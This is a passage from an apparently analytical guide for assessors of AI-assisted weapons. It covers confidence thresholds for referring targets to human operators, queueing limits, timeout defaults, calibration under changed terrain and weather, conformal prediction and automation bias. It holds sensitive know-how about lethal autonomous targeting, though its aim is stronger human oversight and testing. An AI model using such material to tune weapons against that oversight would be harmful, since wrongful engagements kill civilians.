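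The formula also treats approving an attack on a bulldozer and rejecting an attack on a tank as equally bad. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) covers methods that weight the two kinds of error differently. If operators' mistakes are mostly rejected tanks, and rejecting a tank is far less serious than approving a wrong attack, the threshold should stay close to 0.95. A programme that lowers its threshold because of operator error should therefore report separate rates for wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections.

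The operator's error rate, *e*, also changes during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated people whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls with each further case. One of their simulated experts peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. At 70% accuracy, *e* is 0.30, and with *c* at 0.05 the threshold becomes 0.65. Every object in the example scores above 0.65, so applying the formula would stop all referrals.

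Their software behaves similarly, passing more work to the machine as the simulated expert tires. It was more accurate than methods that assume constant human accuracy, but the researchers showed this only with fatigue curves they had written themselves. In their model, the expert doesn't recover until the next session. A military unit can relieve a tired operator or pause the operation, and an assessor should expect it to consider both before it hands more decisions to the weapon.

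### Comparing the machine and the operator case by case

A threshold takes into account only how sure the software is. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate how likely a person is to be right about the same case, using past cases that both the machine and people have judged. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derived the best possible rule, which is to refer a case when the second decider's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than the penalty set for referral. They studied small models that pass cases to larger ones, but they note that this is closely related to deferring to an expert.

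They also showed that a threshold on the machine's confidence alone gives the same result as the best rule if the second decider is equally reliable on every case. The threshold can do badly when the second decider is good at some cases and poor at others, when nobody can label some of the cases reliably, or when conditions have changed since training.

In the example, suppose that 100 of the 200 objects with a score of 0.90 stand in the open, where operators are wrong 2% of the time, and 100 are under netting, where operators are wrong 20% of the time. The software is wrong 10% of the time in both groups. If the software handles all 200, there are 20 mistakes. If operators handle all 200, there are 22. If operators handle the objects in the open and the software handles the netted ones, there are 12 mistakes and 100 referrals instead of 200. No threshold could produce this split, because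 all 200 objects have the same score.

Published tests of learned referral rules often compare them with weak alternatives. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a learned rule for classifying small photographs beat a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.5. However, the fixed rule chose at random among three groups of human labellers, and the researchers had added noise so that each group was good at different objects. Much of the learned rule's advantage probably came from choosing the right group.

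In the split above, the software attacks the netted objects by itself because people find them hard to judge, and ten of those attacks are wrong. Learned deferral methods usually assume that either the machine or the person must give an answer, but a weapon can also hold fire, which may be the best choice when neither can identify the object well. An assessor of a programme that uses learned deferral should ask whether its software can hold fire. Such a programme also has no single threshold for senior officials to approve, so they would need to see which kinds of case the rule withholds from operators.

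### More referrals than operators can review

Now suppose that the operation lasts two hours, with three operators on duty and two minutes for each review. Together they have 360 minutes, enough to review 180 cases, but a threshold of 0.95 sends them 300. The table shows the options for handling this shortfall, assuming that operators are always right when they have the full two minutes and that they take cases in order of arrival.

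| Way out | Cases reviewed | Wrong engagements | Real targets not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two operators, or 80 minutes | 300 | 14 | 0 |
| Lower the threshold to 0.80 | 100 | 34 | 0 |
| Cut each review to 72 seconds | 300 | 14, plus non-targets that operators approve | Those that operators reject |
| Let 120 cases time out and hold fire | 180 | 14 | 100 |
| Let 120 cases time out and fire | 180 | 34 | 0 |

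Adding staff or taking more time does not increase errors, but a unit can rarely find two trained operators in the middle of an operation. Slowing down gives targets time to leave and may expose the unit's own troops for longer.

Lowering the threshold is quick, but it adds 20 unseen errors and leaves 160 of the operators' 360 minutes unused, since 100 reviews take only 200 minutes. A limit on the share of cases referred would use their time better. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that finds the lowest cost while keeping rejected cases below a set share. With a limit of 18%, the system could refer all 100 objects at 0.70 and 80 of those at 0.90, which would leave 26 unseen errors instead of 34.

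The effect of shorter reviews depends on how well operators perform when hurried. The 300 referred cases include 50 non-targets. If operators approve 10 of these, wrong engagements rise from 14 to 24. Shorter reviews cause more wrong engagements than lowering the threshold only if operators approve more than 20 of the 50.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models office work and assumes that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, and that some errors survive any amount of checking. If so, the last 48 seconds of a two-minute review catch fewer errors than any earlier 48 seconds. Only tests with operators can establish whether this holds for identifying vehicles on a screen. Mistakes made in a hurry are also harder to find afterwards, because the record shows that a person approved the attack.

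### The timeout default

The timeout default matters most in this example. The last two rows of the table have the same threshold, operators and 120 unanswered cases, but there are 14 wrong engagements when the system doesn't fire on those cases and 34 when it does. Firing on them produces as many wrong engagements as lowering the threshold to 0.80, even though the threshold is still set to 0.95.

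With a default of "fire", the order of review also affects the number of wrong engagements. Operators might reasonably start with the highest scores, since those objects are most likely to be real targets. The unanswered cases would then include all 100 objects at 0.70, and the number of wrong engagements would rise to 46. If operators started with the lowest scores, it would fall to 26. With a default of "hold fire", there are 14 wrong engagements in any order, and a shortage of time only reduces the number of real targets the weapon attacks.

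*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) reports an experiment, funded by Canada's Department of National Defence, that illustrates the same effect. Volunteers sorted objects on a simulated radar screen into hostile and non-hostile. Each round lasted two minutes and contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. When time ran out, the software labelled the remaining objects at random, a rule the researchers chose for convenience.

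The measured results were close to those of a simple model in which people label ten objects, taking 12 seconds each, and the rest are labelled at random. Under this model, about 20% of the non-hostile objects in a round of 15 would be labelled hostile. That share would be 3% if the software labelled every leftover object non-hostile, and 36% if it labelled them all hostile. The real effect of time pressure may be larger, because the researchers discarded the results of 10 of the 28 volunteers for finishing less than 55% of their tasks.

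Robotics offers an older precedent for waiting until a person answers. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes software that stops and asks a human teacher when its confidence is low. It takes no further action until the teacher answers or a change in the surroundings lifts its confidence above the threshold. In a weapon, that second condition would let a later score override a referral. The researchers also assume that the software can safely pause. A circling drone usually can, but a programme has to explain what holding fire would mean for a munition already in flight.

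A late answer can be as useless as no answer. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated a conveyor belt on which each decision had to arrive within 400 milliseconds, in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*. Once delays passed that deadline, better decisions no longer improved the result. Software made all the decisions in the simulation, but the same applies to an operator who correctly identifies a vehicle a minute after the timeout.

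### Why delay rises so steeply

Even 180 cases in two hours is too many in practice, because operators could handle that many only if a new case arrived each time one of them became free. When cases arrive at random, some come in bunches and have to wait. In the standard queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the average wait is proportional to load/(1 − load), where load is the share of the operators' capacity in use. This factor is 1 at a load of 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100%, the queue and the average wait keep growing.

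As a rough guide, the three operators can stand for one reviewer who takes 40 seconds per case. If review times vary a good deal, the formula gives these average waits before anyone looks at a case:

- 100 referrals in two hours, a load of 56%: about 50 seconds
- 162 referrals, a load of 90%: 6 minutes
- 171 referrals, a load of 95%: nearly 13 minutes

Nine extra cases therefore double the wait. A few difficult cases delay all the others, and the waits would be half as long if every review took the same time. These are long-run averages, and a two-hour operation might end before the queue reached those levels. Even so, they show that operators need spare capacity to answer quickly.

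A surge can overload operators even when their average load is low. At a threshold of 0.80, operators are busy just over half the time. But if half of the 1,000 objects appear within 20 minutes, they produce 50 referrals. The operators can finish only 30 in that time, so 20 are still waiting when the surge ends.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on institutions that receive more submissions than they can review, estimates such delays with Little's law, which gives the average wait as the backlog divided by the rate of work. With a backlog of 20 cases and a rate of 1.5 per minute, the average wait is more than 13 minutes. If all 20 time out and the default is "fire", about six of the attacks will be wrong, because these objects score only 0.70.

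Surges are normal in combat, and enemies sometimes create them on purpose, as in the saturation attacks that Directive 3000.09 mentions in its exemptions. A programme should therefore base its staffing on the busiest few minutes it expects, and show what the weapon does if that estimate is too low.

### Thresholds that move with the queue

One response is to let the threshold change with the operators' workload. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticises the fixed thresholds that social media platforms use to send posts to human reviewers. A fixed threshold creates long delays when many doubtful posts arrive, and when few arrive it leaves reviewers with spare time while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. The paper's rule sends a post to a reviewer when the expected harm of leaving it to the software outweighs the delay that reviewing it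 would cause to other posts.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula for AI systems that answer questions. The formula has the same form as Chow's rule, and sets the threshold at 1 minus the ratio of the cost of one more referral to the cost of an error. The cost of a referral includes the delay it adds for later cases, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the system keeps its own answer.

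The tests used mathematical and medical questions, and set the direct cost of a referral at a quarter of the cost of an error. With those figures, the threshold never rises above about 0.69, even when nobody is waiting. The method also assumes that the experts are always right. For a weapon, accepting the machine's answer means firing, so the rule would have the weapon attack on weaker evidence when its operators were busiest. Applying this question-answering rule to weapons would need a separate argument.

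*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models a review team as a queue with several servers. When the system refers more cases than the team can handle, it raises its permitted error rate until the team can keep up. The statistical guarantee still holds, but only at the higher error rate. A contractor using such a method could truthfully report that the weapon always met its error limit, so an assessor needs to know whether the system raised that limit.

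*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) also lets the system refer fewer cases as the queue grows, but it limits the risk the system may accept without review, which would suit weapons better. For a weapon, this limit would be a minimum confidence threshold that applies however long the queue becomes. The minimum fixes how many cases people must review. If that number exceeds their capacity, no adjustment can keep both the queue and the risk under control. In the example, a minimum of 0.95 requires 600 minutes of review when the operators have 360, so the commander would have to add staff, slow down or accept that the weapon will not attack some targets.

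Wang and Rachev also recommend referring more cases when the software becomes less reliable, but that is likely to be just as the queue fills. In their simulation of a moderation service, the moving threshold cut severe errors to 2.5%, compared with 41% for a fixed threshold chosen to minimise total cost. That gap deserves little weight because the costs were invented and the paper overstates the reviewers' capacity. It uses a combined capacity of 7.5 cases per minute, but five reviewers who each handle 1.2 cases per minute can handle only 6.

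The most relevant human evidence again comes from Kaza and colleagues, in a second experiment with 14 usable participants. Their software chose which radar objects to refer by combining its own uncertainty with people's error rates at different workloads. This led to less serious mistakes than referring a fixed number of objects at random. However, random referral is easy to beat, and the experiment did not compare the software with an ordinary confidence threshold. The researchers also treated missing a hostile object as one and a half times as serious as labelling a harmless one hostile. In a weapon, that ratio would be a policy decision, and many commanders would reverse it.

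In their computer simulations, referring a constant number of well-chosen cases worked almost as well as letting the number vary from batch to batch. If this also holds for weapons, a programme could fix the operators' workload in advance and lose little accuracy. Most research on deferral with limited staff is at an early stage. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that recent methods for handling workload limits mostly learn their rules from stored data before use.

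Operators can also reduce the amount of human review without changing the threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that as a queue grows, it becomes rational for reviewers to check fewer of the machine's outputs and to spend less time on each one they check. With a threshold of 0.95, the system may then still refer 300 cases to operators, who approve many of them with barely a look.

### What to ask a programme for

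An assessor should first find out who chose the threshold and on what authority. An engineer who picks 0.95 because it is common has decided how many wrong engagements to accept, perhaps without realising it. The programme should be able to name an official who accepted that number of wrong engagements.

The programme should also state the costs it assumes for a wrong engagement, a lost target and a delay, and how often it assumes operators are wrong. These figures have to agree with the threshold, because 1 − *t* should equal *c* + *e*. Suppose a programme says that a wrong engagement is 1,000 times as costly as a referral, yet sets the threshold at 0.90. Those figures are consistent only if it assumes that operators are wrong about one time in ten. If its tests show that operators do better than that, the threshold is too low by the programme's own reasoning.

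The staffing plan should accompany the threshold and list the expected number of referrals in the busiest period, the time allowed for each review, the order of review, and the default action if a review times out. A daily average of referrals is not enough to show that operators can do the work.

If the weapon's approval does not specify who may change the threshold during an operation, and within what range, the assessor should ask. The assessor also needs to know whether the software can change the threshold without human approval. Any automatic adjustment should keep the threshold at or above a fixed minimum.

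The system should log every change to the threshold, with the time, the old and new values, the person responsible and the reason. For each engagement, it should also log the score, the threshold in force, the length of the queue, how long the operator looked at the case and whether the outcome resulted from a timeout. In the example where 120 cases time out and the weapon fires, the threshold stays at 0.95, so a log of threshold changes alone would show nothing unusual.

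## Testing whether a high score means a correct identification

Estimates of the errors that operators won't see are accurate only if labels scored 0.98 are right 98% of the time. In the operation with 1,000 labelled objects and a threshold of 0.95, if the 700 labels scored 0.98 are right only 90% of the time, unseen errors rise from 14 to 70. The system still refers the same 300 cases, and the log still shows 700 attacks at 0.98. Better operators would not catch the 56 extra errors, because the system never refers those cases to them.

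Inaccurate scores do less harm below the threshold, because operators review every identification there. If labels scored 0.70 are right only half the time, operators can still reject the wrong ones. An assessor therefore needs to know how well calibrated the scores are above the threshold, but the usual measures of calibration average over the whole scale.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, testers sort cases with known answers into bands by score. For each band, they calculate the average score and the share of labels that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score. The points fall on the diagonal if the software is calibrated and below it if the software is overconfident.

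Calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between score and accuracy, with each band weighted by its number of cases. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 cases are off by 0.08 and the rest are calibrated, so the calibration error is 0.056. It would also be 0.056 if the 700 were calibrated and the 300 referred cases were off by about 0.19. But the first system makes 56 more unseen errors than the second.

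The width of the bands matters too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 equal bands, a common choice. The top band then starts at 0.933. If the threshold for referral is 0.95, that band mixes labels scored 0.94, which an operator would see, with labels scored 0.99, which an operator would not. A reviewer should ask for a band that starts at the threshold.

A system can also be well calibrated without being useful. Software that gave each of the 1,000 objects a score of 0.936 would be perfectly calibrated, since 936 of the labels are right, but operators could not use its scores to tell easy cases from hard ones.

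Neural networks often fail the check even when the scene has not changed. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a network that detects whether an image contains a vehicle. Its raw scores were too close to 0 and 1, and recalibration moved them towards the middle.

### Changed weather, terrain and sensor angle

No published figures show how reliable a weapon's scores remain when conditions change. The best open evidence comes from tests on public image sets, which can show how recognition software fails but not how often a particular weapon would fail.

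Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image-recognition networks that sort satellite and aerial pictures into 10 to 45 categories. On clear pictures, average accuracy was 84% and calibration error was below 0.04. They then added simulated cloud at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, where calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the network. Sensor noise had a larger effect than cloud, and motion blur had a smaller one. Nearly all the networks became overconfident, meaning their confidence scores fell less than their accuracy did.

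The same experiment included a small version of selective referral, in which the researchers set aside the 10% of pictures with the lowest scores and measured accuracy on the rest. This raised accuracy on clear pictures, but the gain shrank to zero as the damage worsened. Across the three kinds of damage, about one picture in ten had a wrong label with a score above 0.9, counting only the half of the pictures that the damage had altered most, as measured using the network. A referral rate that stays flat in bad weather should therefore worry an assessor, because well-calibrated software would refer more cases to operators.

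Tests in good conditions were also a poor guide to which network to choose. The networks' calibration ranking on clear pictures had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). The image damage was simulated, and the researchers trained only a simple final layer on top of each network, so a fully trained system might do better.

Modern networks score about 99% on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, but much of that score can come from the ground around the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central part of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

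The consequences appeared in a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle, ATRNet-STAR. A network trained on images with two plain backgrounds, sandstone and bare soil, was right 96.8% of the time on held-out images from those scenes. It was right 22.8% of the time on images of vehicles among factories, streets and woodland. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

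Shaya also varied the radar's downward viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. When all the training images came from one angle, accuracy at that angle was 83% to 89%. Accuracy averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the training images over more angles did not help.

Specialised training did not prevent these problems in either study. Networks trained on satellite images were more overconfident on damaged images than those trained on ordinary photographs, and a network trained on a large collection of radar images relied on the background more than one trained on photographs. An assessor who asks how a system will perform on new terrain should not accept "trained on military imagery" as an answer.

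### Objects missing from the training set

A vehicle that isn't on the software's list of labels still gets one of those labels, sometimes with a high score. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), developers commonly use a score threshold to reject unknown objects, assuming these objects will score low. Selective referral also assumes that unknown objects will score low.

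Shaya tested a milder version of the problem. The network's training data included images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but images of ten other types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten types correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when its training data included no images of any type at the test angle. It labeled almost 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, but counted only the labels and did not measure the scores. The network was right about the 30 types 69% of the time, so a user might not have noticed how poorly it identified the other ten.

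Research on unknown objects in ATR is fairly new. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) described *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, written with the Army Research Laboratory, as the first work on the subject to their knowledge. Later tests often withhold part of MSTAR from training. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained software on seven of the ten vehicles and used the other three as unknowns. Methods that were better at naming the seven also tended to be better at rejecting the three, which is encouraging. But the unknowns were military vehicles from the same collection, and the more important unknowns for the law of war are buses, tractors and ambulances.

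### Deception

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure. The Department also requires the military services to design weapons that use AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

Unlike errors caused by bad weather, errors caused by deception are deliberate. Sikar and colleagues note that attacks on recognition software aim to make it give wrong answers with high confidence. The error rate on ordinary images therefore does not limit how high the error rate could be against an enemy who is trying to cause errors. A reviewer should ask whether a team independent of the developer tried to deceive the system, and should see that team's results separately from the general accuracy figures. The team's results will be out of date once the enemy adapts.

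### When targets are rarer than in testing

A score can also become misleading when the software works exactly as it did in testing. Suppose that half the vehicles on a test range were targets, and that "target" labels with a score of 0.95 were right 95% of the time. The weapon is then used in a valley where one vehicle in twenty is a target. If targets and other vehicles are each as likely as before to get that label and score, the label will be right only half the time.

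| Place | Targets scored 0.95 | Other vehicles scored 0.95 | Share of these labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range with 1,000 targets and 1,000 other vehicles | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Valley with 100 targets and 1,900 other vehicles | 19 | 19 | 50% |

A label that scores 0.95 now has about a 0.5 probability of being correct. A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The odds that a vehicle is a target have fallen from even to 1 to 19, so the assessor divides by 19 and gets even odds. Only labels that scored about 0.997 on the range would be right 95% of the time in the valley. George and colleagues had the same effect in mind when they imagined one sensor reading over Kiev and over New York.

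The false alarm rate does not show this effect, though *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar ATR, lists it among the standard performance measures. The rate is the share of non-targets that the software wrongly calls targets. For labels scored 0.95, it is 1% in both rows of the table, although the share of attacks that are wrong rises from one in twenty to one in two. A reviewer should ask for the share of wrong attacks and the mix of vehicles used to calculate it.

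If a programme knows the new mix, it can correct the scores, but more cases then fall below the threshold. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on CLINC, a public set of typed requests to a chatbot. When requests outside the software's scope rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the answers it accepted were right. An exact correction brought this back to 93.5%, but the software then answered fewer than half the requests. In a weapon, the unanswered cases would go to operators. During a war, nobody knows the exact mix of vehicles in a valley, especially when it changes between a market day and a curfew.

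### Recalibration

Developers usually correct bad scores by adjusting them after training. In temperature scaling, the most common method, they divide the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into scores. They choose the constant that best fits a set of labelled images. This works well when the new images resemble that set. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the constant on 400 clear pictures and then applied it to pictures with moderate cloud. The average calibration error of the satellite-trained networks went from 0.400 to 0.403.

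Refitting the constant for the new conditions requires labelled images from there, which a unit arriving in a new theatre won't have. Some methods don't need labels, but *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that the existing ones assume too high an accuracy in the new conditions. It proposes a method that estimates this accuracy more realistically.

Combining several networks looks more promising, though the evidence is mixed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, from everyday photographs to chest X-rays, and tested them on real changes such as a different hospital scanner. Averaging several models was among the most effective ways to keep scores calibrated. Lehmann and colleagues found that averaging helped only partly, and for one network it made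 calibration worse under heavy cloud. Their combined models differed only in the final layer, which may explain the weaker result.

Both studies also found that improving calibration in changed conditions can worsen it in normal ones. Roschewitz and colleagues report that this happened often. One method that Lehmann and colleagues tried roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. A programme has to decide which conditions matter more, and an assessor can ask who made that decision.

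Even perfect recalibration does not make hard cases easier to identify. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling made scores more accurate on a set of small photographs without making the software any better at choosing which cases to accept. In the example, recalibration would lower the 700 scores from 0.98 to 0.90. All 1,000 objects would then fall below the threshold of 0.95 and need 2,000 minutes of review, but the three operators have only 360. If the threshold were lowered to 0.85, the weapon would attack 900 objects without review, with 90 unseen errors, compared with 70 before recalibration. However, the commander could now use the scores to estimate how many errors to expect.

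### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection adds a second check. It measures how far an image is from the training images and refers it to an operator if the distance is too great. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), a group of US Navy and Air Force researchers and a contractor, tested this on public radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks on simulated images with added noise and examined four of the networks closely.

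The detector raised many false alarms. It flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images without added noise as unfamiliar, yet the networks labelled 91% to 99% of these images correctly. It flagged 16% to 32% of real radar images from similar angles. The networks mislabelled 8% to 24% of the real images that the detector did not flag. The researchers concluded that the detector could not substitute for a measure of accuracy.

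The networks were less accurate on the real images that the detector flagged than on the others. A flag from such a detector may therefore be useful as an extra reason to refer a case, but the absence of a flag is not a reason to trust an identification. The false alarms also lengthen the operators' queue.

Shaya suggests a simpler rule that uses data the sensor already records. The system would compare the viewing angle with the nearest angle in its reference images of each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This would work whatever the score, but only for conditions the system can measure.

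### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often such sets will contain the true label. Developers first take labelled images that the software did not train on and measure how poorly each image fits its true label. They then choose a cut-off that includes, for example, 95% of those true labels. For a new image, the software lists every label within the cut-off. If the list contains only "tank", the system might act, and if it contains "tank" and "truck", the system would refer the case to an operator.

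The method guarantees that, on average over many cases, the list contains the true label at least 95% of the time. It works with any trained classifier, even one whose scores are poor. But *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) states that the method needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and new cases must be equally likely. New terrain, new kinds of vehicle and deliberate deception break this assumption.

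A contractor could easily overstate the guarantee even where it holds. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the 95% applies to the procedure, not to any one prediction. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 cases produce a single label and 300 produce several, and that the weapon acts only on the 700. The guarantee allows 50 misses in total, and all 50 may be among those 700. About 7% of the weapon's attacks would then be wrong under a "95% guarantee". The paper also warns that a single-label version of the method can report very high confidence for an unfamiliar object.

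Developers can calibrate each class separately, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* does. This prevents a high success rate on tanks from hiding a low one on ambulances. But it requires enough labelled images of ambulances, and *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that real applications often have far fewer images than the standard benchmarks.

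### Restricting use to tested conditions

The remaining remedy is to let the weapon act on its own scores only in conditions where testers have checked those scores. The Department's ethical principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces, already call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them. For selective referral, this would require a list of permitted terrain, weather, sensor angles and target types. In any case outside the list, the weapon would refer the decision to an operator or hold fire.

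This is the most dependable of the remedies, but it works only if someone notices that conditions are no longer on the list. A system can measure its angle, position and perhaps the cloud cover, but not a change in what the same image means, such as when families begin to flee in the type of truck the army had been using. In *Available Guardrails*, a comparable change wasn't visible in the inputs, and monitoring detected a small change of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. After a somewhat larger change, fresh labels restored most of the accuracy, but the software could then accept only about half as many cases.

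### Tests to require

The main evidence should be a table of the test cases that scored above the threshold, with a row for each combination of environment and target type showing the number of cases and the number of wrong labels. A calibration error can accompany the table but not replace it, since Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this measure is unreliable on small test sets.

A short run without errors proves little. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result in 300 cases therefore rules out only error rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, *n* cases without an error rule out only rates above about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Rainey and colleagues had 114 real images from a steep angle, so even a perfect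 result there would have ruled out only error rates above about 2.6%.

When a test finds some errors, testers can use an exact upper bound instead of the rule of three. With 14 errors in 700 cases, the observed rate is 2% but the bound is about 3%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a method for setting thresholds in image classification, calculates such a bound for the accepted cases and raises it to account for the number of thresholds tried. If a programme tries ten thresholds and reports the one with no errors in 300 cases, this correction raises the bound from 1% to about 1.8%.

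These numbers apply to each row of the table. Four environments and five target types make 20 rows, so a 1% bound on each requires 6,000 error-free cases above the threshold. The cases also have to be separate. Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so 300 frames of the same truck are closer to one case than to 300. A programme that can't collect this much data can still ask for approval for fewer conditions.

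Reviewers should require a matching table for vehicles that are not targets, including types the developers left out of training. It should show how many scored above the threshold as targets. Here too, if none of 300 buses gets a false high score, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 19 wrong attacks in a valley with 1,900 harmless vehicles.

Finally, the programme should repeat Shaya's check with the vehicles blanked out of the images, which takes little extra work. If the software can still identify the vehicles, some of its accuracy comes from the test range and may not hold on different ground.

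## Testing whether operators judge the referred cases well

Selective referral is better than using the software alone only if operators decide the referred cases better than the software would have. In the operation with 1,000 labelled objects and a threshold of 0.95, the system refers 300 objects, of which 250 are real targets. An operator who approves all 300 without examining any is right 83% of the time but prevents none of the 50 wrong attacks. A programme could therefore report 83% accuracy on referred cases even if its operators do not improve on the software's decisions.

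### What referral does to the operator's task

Operators receive the cases with the poorest evidence. The software gives a vehicle a low score because branches cover it, it is far away, or it looks unlike anything in the training data, and the operator often sees the same image. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, warn that a person in the loop may have to base decisions on automated inputs they cannot evaluate independently. An operator with a second camera or a radio link to a nearby patrol can add new information, but one with only the software's image can add little more than human eyesight and general knowledge.

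Operators also no longer see the easy cases, such as clear tanks scored at 0.98, which would probably help them judge a half-hidden one. Referral also raises the share of wrong labels they see. In the example, about 6% of all 1,000 labels are wrong, but 17% of those referred at a threshold of 0.95 are. If the unit is short of time and lowers the threshold to 0.80, the figure rises to 30%. Operators used to rejecting one vehicle in six should then reject nearly one in three, and they may not know that anything has changed.

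Being told that a machine has deferred can also change how people judge a case. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually evaluate deferral by simulation, assuming that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who each decided how to treat nine patients with acute breathing failure. They decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw a message that the AI deferred to the clinician in place of each wrong prediction.

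On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians made accurate treatment decisions 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Deferral recovered part of the loss. However, clinicians who saw the deferral message more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment than when they worked without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferred prediction might be either positive or negative for the condition.

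The equivalent error with a weapon would be to reject a real target, which is usually the less serious mistake. But a crew that expects to be attacked might make the opposite error, so this result does not show which way the effect would go for weapons. It does mean that an error rate measured when operators work alone may be wrong for referred cases, and so may a threshold based on it.

The information shown with a referral also affects how well people judge it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed people 80 wildlife photographs on which software had deferred, and asked whether each contained an animal. With each photograph, participants saw the software's guess, a notice that it had deferred, both or neither. They did significantly better when they saw only the deferral notice.

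A weapons programme should not copy this without checking its own figures. The researchers chose the photographs so that the software's guess was right on half of them, which made the guess worthless. In the running example, labels scored 0.90 are right nine times out of ten, so hiding them would discard useful information. As a compromise, operators could record their own answer before seeing the label. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier work in which this order reduced overreliance, but notes that it slows people down. A crew with a long queue would therefore be tempted to skip recording their own answer first.

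### Aircraft identification with AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

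*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 10 seconds for each easier image and 7 seconds for each harder one. After giving an answer, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

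Participants switched in response to AI advice 23% of the time. Switching was about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds, which is discouraging for selective referral because operators receive the hard cases. But the harder rounds also allowed less time and always came last, so the experiment cannot show which of these factors caused the increase. The estimated chance of switching on AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore leave operators more inclined to accept its advice than no introduction.

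However, switching was probably sensible for many of these participants. They averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to accept advice from a source described as well tested.

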